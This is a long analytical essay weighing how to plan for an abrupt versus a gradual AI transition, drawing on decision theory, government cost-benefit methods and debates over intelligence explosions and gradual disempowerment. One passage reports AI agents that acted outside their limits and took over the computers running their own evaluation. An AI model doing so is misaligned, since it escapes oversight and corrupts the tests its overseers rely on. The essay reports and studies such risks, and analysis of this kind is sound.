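Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the guaranteed good. It can be timid, which means that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Or it can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They find both fanaticism and timidity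 implausible, and they don't explore giving up transitivity in depth.

The devil's trades are the argument against fanaticism, since each trade looks reasonable but together they lead to almost certain death. The argument against timidity also proceeds by small steps. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of producing a golden ticket, which starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it fails and saves 999. That seems much better than the original. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and otherwise nobody is saved.

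If every step is an improvement and transitivity holds, the last machine is better than the first. For a step to be an improvement, the larger prize has to make up for a small drop in probability, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who always accepts such trades can continue until the probability is arbitrarily small, and ends up a fanatic. To stop the series, a timid theory has to reject one of the improvements. This implies that one life in an unlikely failure matters more than saving ten times as many lives in a success that is 99 times as likely.

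Timidity also has a stranger problem. The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good things can get, so that improvements near the ceiling count for little. How close the world is to that ceiling may then depend on everything that has ever happened. Beckstead and Thomas think it absurd that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because many good things happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, raises the same objection using events in ancient Egypt, and he thinks such problems are bad enough to make fanaticism the better choice.

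Fanatics have to accept odd consequences too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game saves two lives if heads comes up on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one expected life, so the expected total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected lives therefore prefers this game to saving any guaranteed finite number, although the number it actually saves will be finite. Whatever the result, they would rather swap it for another game, and they know this before they start. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatical theories conflict with very plausible principles in cases like this, even if they don't use expected value. Such theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite certainty.

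### Rounding down to zero

One response to Pascal's mugging is to ignore very small probabilities, which would let Pascal keep his wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat such probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes, because maximising expected utility can otherwise make them very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death.

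The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to compare with the threshold. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of many slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignores every possibility below the threshold could therefore ignore the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas suggest avoiding this by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes, for example the worst and best one-in-a-million outcomes, except to break ties. They still consider this an especially implausible kind of timidity.

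Small risks can also add up. About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, so an average American has about a one-in-three-million chance of dying that way on any given day. Someone who ignores risks below a threshold of one in a million would never wear a seat belt. Over 50 years, the risk comes to about 1 in 160. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to policies instead of individual decisions, so the driver would choose between always and never wearing a seat belt.

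A similar problem arises when a risk is spread across many people. *Against the de minimis principle* objects that people who use a threshold may ignore even a certain death. Suppose a pollutant will kill exactly one of a city's ten million residents, and nobody knows which. Each resident's risk is below one in a million, so people using that threshold would ignore it for every resident, even though one of them is certain to die.

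### Three different probabilities

Whether an abrupt AI transition resembles the mugging depends on which probability is tiny. At least three are involved, and an invented example shows how they combine:

| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| An abrupt transition happens | 10% |
| It ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, if it happens | 20% |
| One person's effort prevents that catastrophe, if it would otherwise occur | 1 in 10 million |

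The product is two in a billion. With eight billion people alive, this effort saves 16 lives in expectation.

Neither of the first two figures is small. The 10% is near the low end of the range suggested earlier for fast acceleration. The 20% matches Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives this century, although his estimate was not specific to an abrupt transition. People can dispute both numbers with ordinary evidence, such as METR's measurements. Pascal has no such evidence about the mugger's magic, and he considers the offer only because the promised reward is so large.

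The third figure is tiny mainly because one person is a small part of a large effort. If 10,000 people each had the same effect and their effects added up, they would prevent one in a thousand of these catastrophes and save 160,000 lives in expectation. Similarly, a voter might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election. If the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people, the expected benefit of voting is $5,000, and most people would not consider voting for that reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

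Safety engineering is a slightly weaker comparison. An engineer may fix a fault that would cause a crash on one flight in ten million. If the fleet makes 30 million flights, the repair prevents about three crashes, so the engineer can be fairly sure of having saved someone. An abrupt AI transition can happen only once, and most people who work on it will never know whether they made a difference.

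Voters also know how their votes add up, whereas nobody knows how individual efforts in AI safety research do, and the one-in-ten-million estimate could be far too high. If the chance were one in a trillion, the effort would save only 0.00016 expected lives, and most people could do more good elsewhere. Efforts can also backfire. If the work were 60% likely to help by the assumed amount and 40% likely to do equal harm, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 16 to about three.

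Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, complicates the comparison with voting. His mugger uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future to persuade someone in a pub to buy him a pint, since even everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting whether humanity survives. As with voting, only the last probability, that the single act changes the outcome, is tiny. One reply is to ask what would happen if a great many people did the same. If a million people bought a stranger a pint, there would be no more reason to expect the danger from AI to fall than to rise, but a million people working competently on AI safety would probably make a noticeable difference.

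This also affects what someone who ignores small probabilities should do. If they ignore the best and worst one-in-a-million outcomes for the world, a 2% chance of catastrophe is still far too large to ignore, and reducing it by two in a billion saves about 16 lives in expectation. If they instead ignore any chance below one in a million of personally making a difference, the effort is worth nothing. But then none of the 10,000 people would act, even though together they could expect to save 160,000 lives. The first approach seems more sensible, and it still gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger. Kosonen (2023) similarly argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people can discount tiny probabilities and still give priority to the far future.

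In 2013 Yudkowsky himself denied that the case for AI safety rests on tiny probabilities. He was right about the first two probabilities in the table. The third is tiny for almost anyone, but with these figures the prize doesn't have to be astronomical to make up for it. The same money can even save more than the 16 expected lives if it is spent on something ordinary. Harris's *Summary*, a guide to Wilkinson's paper, uses an example in which £1,500 spent on mosquito nets will very probably save a life. At that price, a person whose AI work cost more than about £24,000 would save more people alive today by giving the money to buy nets. By contrast, a mugger who was free to keep raising his offer could always promise enough to outweigh any donation to nets.

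The result changes if future people count. With a quadrillion of them at stake, the same two-in-a-billion probability amounts to two million expected lives. Even much smaller probabilities would then seem to justify large sacrifices, so the dispute over fanaticism starts to matter.

### Counting only people alive today

Governments choose for whole populations, so their efforts can have a much larger chance of changing the outcome. The stakes are also large even counting only people alive today. Ord points out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused.

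Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. These methods start from how much money people trade for small changes in their own risk of death, for example when they buy smoke alarms or demand higher wages for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one expected life. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest figure and $11.8 million as its main one.

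Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then suppose the whole benefit comes ten years later and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

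With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points and less cautious assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost. This result is harder to believe, because Shulman and Thornley put the total risk from these three sources at about 1.85% per decade. A 0.1-point reduction would remove about a twentieth of that risk, while a 0.5-point reduction would remove more than a quarter. They give no detailed evidence for either reduction. For the 0.1-point reduction, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that might be ours, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

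AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so we can infer little about AI alone from the result for the whole programme. But by the same method, under the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 65,000. Suppose the invented example describes the next decade, with a 10% chance of an abrupt transition and a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe. The money would need to prevent only about one in 1,300 of those catastrophes. If it prevented one in a hundred, it would be worth spending even if the chance of an abrupt transition were slightly below 1%.

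This seems a modest requirement, although nobody has shown that $10 billion of research would meet it. The calculation also assumes that every AI catastrophe would kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimate, which Shulman and Thornley use for AI, covers existential catastrophes, which could include a permanent loss of human control that most people survive. Even if only half of the catastrophes killed that many people, the money would need to prevent only about one in 650 of them.

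More expensive measures are much harder to justify this way. One that cost the United States $2 trillion would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, or about 15% of the total risk in the example. Several countries could share the cost, since all of them would benefit. A government also can't approve every large programme just because each one passes the test separately. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) discusses a society that faces five major catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, and shows that it may be right to avert only three. Paying to avert the first few leaves people poorer, so they feel the cost of the next one more.

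Counting future generations would justify far larger costs. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that considered the loss of those generations overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They expect voters to reject this, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much. They still want governments to fund some things that mainly help future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only as far as people alive today are willing to pay.

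## What is the case for putting the gradual scenario first?

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculations for governments start from a probability of catastrophe. Some people who want to plan mainly for the gradual scenario deny that anyone has a usable estimate of it. Others will grant an estimate but think preparing for a sudden jump takes effort away from better work or does harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Electric power did little for factory productivity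 for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around the production line. Wide adoption of AI also doesn't necessarily mean heavy use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The blog post *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, although its author thinks the policy conclusions may be correct. More basically, Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probability to it. Someone could accept all of this mainline forecast and still want to hedge against a discontinuity, so their case against preparing for sudden superintelligence needs support other than the forecast.

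### Should governments use the forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only their own judgement to justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the large ones that nobody has seen. But nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI, and nobody has a reliable model of how it would happen.

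Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than 12%. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

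Narayanan and Kapoor show why trusting whoever has the better track record can't settle this for very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, and even there the difference in their scores is tiny. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another. A superb record on elections is therefore almost no evidence of whether someone's probability of extinction is thousands of times too high.

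They also argue on moral grounds that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans a model has to explain the ban to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's guess of 3% is a weak explanation.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that vague words are worse than numbers. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers and officials variously called an invasion improbable, a distinct possibility and something that would not happen. Metaculus forecasts at least showed which way forecasters' opinion was moving, rising from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

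An example in the same reply supports this in a way its author probably didn't intend. Someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 by itself, ten times the stated total. Nobody could have spotted the problem if the person had said only "very unlikely".

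Aryeh Englander raised the objection that seems hardest to answer in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. He asked how anyone could be confident, if the forecasts are this unreliable, that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would raise the risk. Englander supported policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but wanted them to help if the danger is high as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That principle is reasonable for bans and licences, but much less relevant to government spending on research.

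Their criticism also applies more to estimates of the chance that an abrupt transition ends in catastrophe than to estimates of the chance that one happens at all. The latter depends partly on the speed of AI progress, which people can measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is achievable and useful. They also say that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation can therefore keep using its best guess, while a legislature needs reasons that people who don't share that guess could accept.

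Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that more research could show the danger to be zero. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. But the astronomers had seven years to look again, and in an abrupt AI transition the decisive observation might come too late to be useful.

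### Precautions that make other dangers worse

Even a sound forecast would not justify a precaution that does more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as export controls, developer licences or a ban on open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). If only a handful of companies had powerful AI, a government could monitor them all, which might be essential against a superintelligence.

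But those companies would also gain power over everyone else, and only their own researchers would have the access that safety work needs. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in the model exposes all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the model leaks, or a rival learns to build it, a society that relied on restricting access to it has few other defences. Some of these measures could even make AI more powerful. For example, a model that has to judge whether its user is dangerous will do it better with access to the user's search history.

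Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to take a shock and recover from it. In the case of phishing, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one, so training it to refuse does little good. Email filters and safer browsers work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some ways of building resilience, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

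The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but argued that its dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers expecting them, and that this might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They say controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly and were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available systems are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to keep tightening its controls.

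Governments have sometimes proposed or imposed restrictions that were too broad. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The American government also restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

In their reply, they concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that a short delay before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far, and blame this on how badly the United States handles ordinary policymaking.

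If AI made ten years of progress in one year during an abrupt transition, a three-month lag behind the leader would equal two and a half years at the old pace. Delaying rivals by three months would then achieve much more than it does now, but it would also leave the leader with far more power over everyone else, which is the danger Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. An abrupt transition would therefore increase both the benefits and the dangers of nonproliferation, and it isn't obvious which would increase faster.

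The slow adoption that Kapoor and Narayanan predict also creates a problem for resilience. If hospitals need decades to reorganise around AI, they will probably need years to adopt AI-assisted defences, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. In an abrupt transition, society would have only the resilience it had already built, so anyone who fears one has at least as much reason as Kapoor and Narayanan to want society to start building resilience now.

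### Learning from systems that exist

Another reason to concentrate on the gradual scenario is that safety researchers can only experiment on systems that exist. Google DeepMind's research plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. DeepMind assumes this mainly because AI progress has not looked so discontinuous up to now. Under this assumption, researchers can test a safety method on each generation of systems and find its flaws before the next generation arrives. DeepMind accepts that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, its researchers would very likely have missed some major problem.

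The assumption concerns inputs rather than calendar time, so progress could be continuous in DeepMind's sense and still extremely fast. Continuity gives researchers something relevant to study, but they also need time to study it. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, software efficiency would double about eight times during a three-month safety test, so the results would be out of date when they came in.

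In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive at one discontinuous moment but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In a discontinuous world, it argues, people can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it at first declined to release. It argues that the way to make the next system safe in a continuous world is to learn from the current one. The company therefore releases models step by step, to see how people misuse them and to give society time to adapt.

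Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes the company's account of this history. Brundage, who was closely involved in the release of GPT-2, said that OpenAI published the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, exactly as it now recommends. If he is right, the company's caution in 2019 didn't depend on expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and believing that progress is continuous is no reason to abandon that caution.

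In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, says that OpenAI doesn't make clear what "continuous" means and that its plan relies on unproven assumptions. The first criticism seems fair, because in the same document OpenAI expects AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years and the world afterwards to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, which few legislators would call gradual. OpenAI does say that it may be wrong about how progress will unfold, and that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

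OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement. That is consistent with learning from each system in turn, but it gives up the idea that continued release is the natural way to learn. In 2026 the company paused some training after its agents had acted outside their limits. During one test, the agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. A company that releases models to the public learns about those models, but the most dangerous ones may be those it still uses only internally. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty, because they expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development.

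### Can a company choose a gradual transition?

Preferring a gradual transition is different from predicting one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition is better because people can adapt, and work out what they want, while the stakes are relatively low. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders tried to reconstruct the strongest argument for OpenAI's strategy, though neither fully believes it. They argue that building AI sooner could make the takeoff slower. If companies wait, unused computing power piles up, and using it all at once when they start again could cause a larger jump than carrying on would have. By not waiting, a company would give up some time now for more time during the takeoff, when researchers could experiment on much more powerful systems.

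One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another defended moving faster by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is very hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if the company accelerates and 1% if it doesn't. In the second, unused computing power matters a lot and alignment is only tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

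The result comes almost entirely from assuming that the fast world is close to hopeless. Acceleration loses one percentage point there and gains 45 in the slow one, so it looks better unless the fast world is more than 45 times as likely. If acceleration instead lost ten points in the fast world and gained ten in the slow one, the decision would depend on which world was more likely. A company using this argument has to show that early work can't do much in an abrupt transition, an assumption that gives people a convenient reason to keep building.

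### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that the gradual scenario is more likely because innovation in almost every field consists mostly of many small improvements, spread across many organisations that copy and trade with one another. Very large single advances are rare. To leap far ahead of the rest of the world, one team would have to find an improvement unlike nearly all earlier ones, or a great many ordinary ones that nobody else had.

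Narayanan (2026) makes a related argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave to machine-learning researchers in July 2026. He takes seriously the possibility that a company will soon announce an AI that built its own successor, but thinks this could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests thousands of small changes, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, which software has been able to do in a limited way for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide, because any company's progress depends on the ideas of all of them.

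He expects early self-improvement to help with qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. Better AI research also would not automatically bring the powers people associate with superintelligence. Developing a new medical treatment, for example, often requires trials that take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and progress in AI research alone would not remove that wait. His team's measurements give some support to this view. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, while their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time and knowing when they have failed, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

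But AI research may need less reliability than medicine does. A company can let its agents try a hundred ideas, check the results and throw away ninety-nine. Some of the most valuable improvements in AI are the kind Narayanan says computers can verify. The advances in mathematics that Christiano cites, which came after the keynote, fit the same pattern because other mathematicians or a computer can check a proof.

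Hanson's point about small steps is also much weaker if one company can run its own research community. With the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden imagined, a company could privately make a very large number of ordinary discoveries before its competitors did, without needing a single brilliant one. Hanson's argument still holds against a strict jump from one clever idea. It also holds as long as experiments, computing power or outside ideas limit what the extra labour can do, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks gives some reason to think they will.

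If Hanson's argument led a planner to put the probability of an abrupt transition at 1%, the abrupt scenario's share in the funder's example would be about 12 of the 1,150 units of work. Others already provide far more than that, so the planner would not fund any more.

### Catastrophe without a jump

The gradual scenario could also be dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden jump or any AI that sets out to seize power.

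The case starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to keep the public reasonably content. Ideas and customs survive only if humans take them up. As AI does more of this work, these institutions can carry on with less human participation, and the pressure on them to serve human interests weakens. An individual company or government can't easily refuse to use AI, because its competitors will use it.

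Changes in one area then make the others worse. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for political influence and push for rules that favour more automation. A government that gets its revenue from those companies depends less on its citizens. AI-written news and entertainment can make all this seem normal. Nobody has to intend the result, and there may be no single moment when people could see they were about to lose control.

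Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow, systemic harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press deserve more attention than sudden takeover. They compare this shift of focus to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as an overt AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually add up to a catastrophe. But they don't expect the slow harms to threaten humanity's existence, and they think human control will remain central to how organisations use AI. Someone who accepts their view of ordinary institutions will find Kulveit's scenario much less likely.

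If Kulveit and colleagues are right, more is at stake in the gradual scenario than most of the earlier calculations assumed. That would move some of the funder's effort towards it, but wouldn't reduce the value of work on an abrupt transition. Most of the 1,000 units that others devote to the gradual scenario may also do nothing about gradual disempowerment, because companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from failing but hardly any to keep human labour necessary. In that case, a unit spent on gradual disempowerment could be worth more than one spent on an abrupt transition.

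An abrupt transition could cause the same loss of influence more quickly. If AI made most human labour unnecessary within two years, governments would stop depending on taxes from wages even if no AI system had rebelled. Work on how citizens could keep their power once their labour is no longer needed would therefore matter in both scenarios, although many political remedies would take longer than two years.

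### What alarm costs

Preparing for an AI discontinuity takes money, and warning about it takes public attention. In September 2026, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected angrily to both in *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026). She wrote that AI would not take off in the next six months, while other things certainly would happen or were already happening, including the American congressional election in November, Russia's war against Ukraine, climate change, and inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate corporations. She thinks "AI" is a bad name for what are really problems of governance. She also complained that Britain was spending £100 million a year on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and described its staff as lobbyists for the technology industry.

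The money is the weaker part of the complaint. By her own figure, the institute costs less than a hundredth of 1% of British public spending, so cutting it entirely would free almost nothing for the climate. Attention is scarcer, because a parliament has only so many weeks for legislation, and a week spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on election security. The problems on her list are certain to need attention, so work on an unlikely danger has to offer much more leverage to displace them.

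Her forecast covers only six months, however, so someone could agree with it and still expect an abrupt transition within the decade. She also gives little argument for it beyond the view that the real intelligence explosion has been going on since people invented writing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand reasons from people who predict catastrophe, it seems fair to ask the same of people who rule one out.

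Raising the alarm can also damage a planner's credibility. A danger with a 20% chance of happening will fail to occur four times out of five, and the public may not distinguish a sensible hedge from a false prediction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again. Honest forecasters make such revisions when the evidence changes, but a minister who had relied on each version in turn would look foolish. Restrictions can also provoke organised resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together in 2024 largely while fighting California's AI safety bill. Some were companies protecting their profits. Others, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, thought the government was overstepping its authority for reasons it hadn't justified. An established opposition makes later bills harder to pass, including those that address more ordinary harms.

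These downsides depend a lot on what people say. "This will probably not happen, and we are spending a little in case it does" remains true if nothing happens, but a claim that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year would turn out false, and people would then trust later warnings less. Quiet work, such as research on controlling AI agents, takes up hardly any public attention.

### Arguing with someone who grants the low probability

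Suppose a funder has considered slow adoption, the smooth record of AI progress and Hanson's argument that most innovations are small, and still gives an abrupt transition a 10% chance. These may be good reasons to put the chance at 10% rather than 50%, but the estimate already takes them into account, so the funder can't use them again to dismiss it.

Another objection is that forecasts are unreliable, so the 10% is largely a personal judgement. That may be enough for a funder spending their own money, but it is a poor basis for restricting other people.

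Arguments about the downsides of preparation, or whether it works, apply even when nobody disputes the forecast. In the earlier table, the light hedge lost 1 unit in the gradual scenario and gained 20 in an abrupt one, so it was worthwhile if the probability of an abrupt scenario was above about 5%. If the hedge also concentrated power, doing 2 units of harm in the gradual scenario, it would be worthwhile only above 13%, and the funder should drop it. If the new systems were also so unfamiliar that the hedge achieved only half the 20-unit gain, the threshold would rise to 23%.

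These adjustments depend on the particular hedge. A licensing regime that keeps advanced AI in a few companies could require nearly all of them, because it concentrates power, restricts people who don't share the forecast, uses legislative time and gives opponents something to organise against. A grant to study how to control fast-improving AI agents does almost none of this. The main doubt about the grant is whether today's agents are similar enough to future ones for the results to apply.

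## Which preparations help in both scenarios?

A grant to study AI agents is easier to defend than a licensing regime because its lasting effects would be better if the abrupt transition never came. Planners can judge other preparations the same way, by asking what each would do in the scenario it wasn't designed for.

Defending against cyberattacks is one preparation that helps in both scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures, including one where AI progress stalls around 2026 for lack of data and money. In one ending of that future, cybercrime still rises, but large companies and essential services have good AI-assisted defences. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. Its developer urges everyone to upgrade their security, but few do, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. The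 story is fiction and doesn't show that either ending is likely, but neither requires a takeoff, and the defences are worth having in both.

A measure that is worth funding for its benefits in the gradual scenario alone can be justified without a forecast. But planners with limited budgets still need a forecast to choose between projects. Suppose one project does 3 units of good in the gradual scenario and 10 in an abrupt transition, while another does 5 in the gradual scenario and none in an abrupt transition. The first is the better choice only if the probability of an abrupt transition is above about 17%.

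Other measures are useful in only one scenario. A team trained to shut down AI research in a data centre within an hour would have little to do if AI advanced steadily for 20 years, but it would still draw salaries and interrupt a few experiments. A ten-year programme to retrain workers would be of little use if their jobs disappeared in two years.

The most contentious measures help in one scenario and do harm in the other. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. If the alternative were an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in the next few years, this delay could save everyone. If AI would otherwise have arrived gradually, with time to correct mistakes, the delay could make people wait many extra years for medical treatments that AI would have helped discover.

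### The case for preparing now

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for preparation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The more than 20 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Some of them work for the companies they want governments to watch more closely. Their involvement makes the warning harder to dismiss as outsiders' alarm, though AI companies may also benefit if people believe their products will soon be that powerful.

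Chan and colleagues focus on the same software feedback loop as Davidson and Houlden. To gauge how large an automated research staff could be, they estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

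They also average estimates from three areas of AI research and calculate that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, with no immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research. But it is generous in leaving out limits on computing power and data, and in keeping *r*, the returns to further research, at about 1.4 throughout. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls as software approaches its limits.

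Chan and colleagues concede that frictions could prevent an explosion. The central estimates of *r* in the three areas are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below one, where progress would slow. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

They find the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to, and researchers can already learn something from very small experiments. Training data could also run short. AI can generate practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but fields such as biology may depend on slower feedback from the real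 world.

For tasks that are hard to automate, the paper gives only a theoretical result that automation could in principle advance quickly enough to overcome them. It gives no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. The most important of these processes is training a new model, which can take three months or more.

Direct estimates exist for only one of these frictions, diminishing returns, and they leave open the possibility that it would prevent an explosion. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could accept nearly every finding in the paper and still put the probability of an explosion at 10%. But Chan and colleagues' argument for preparing doesn't depend on a high probability. They argue that an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to design their responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

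### Sorting the measures

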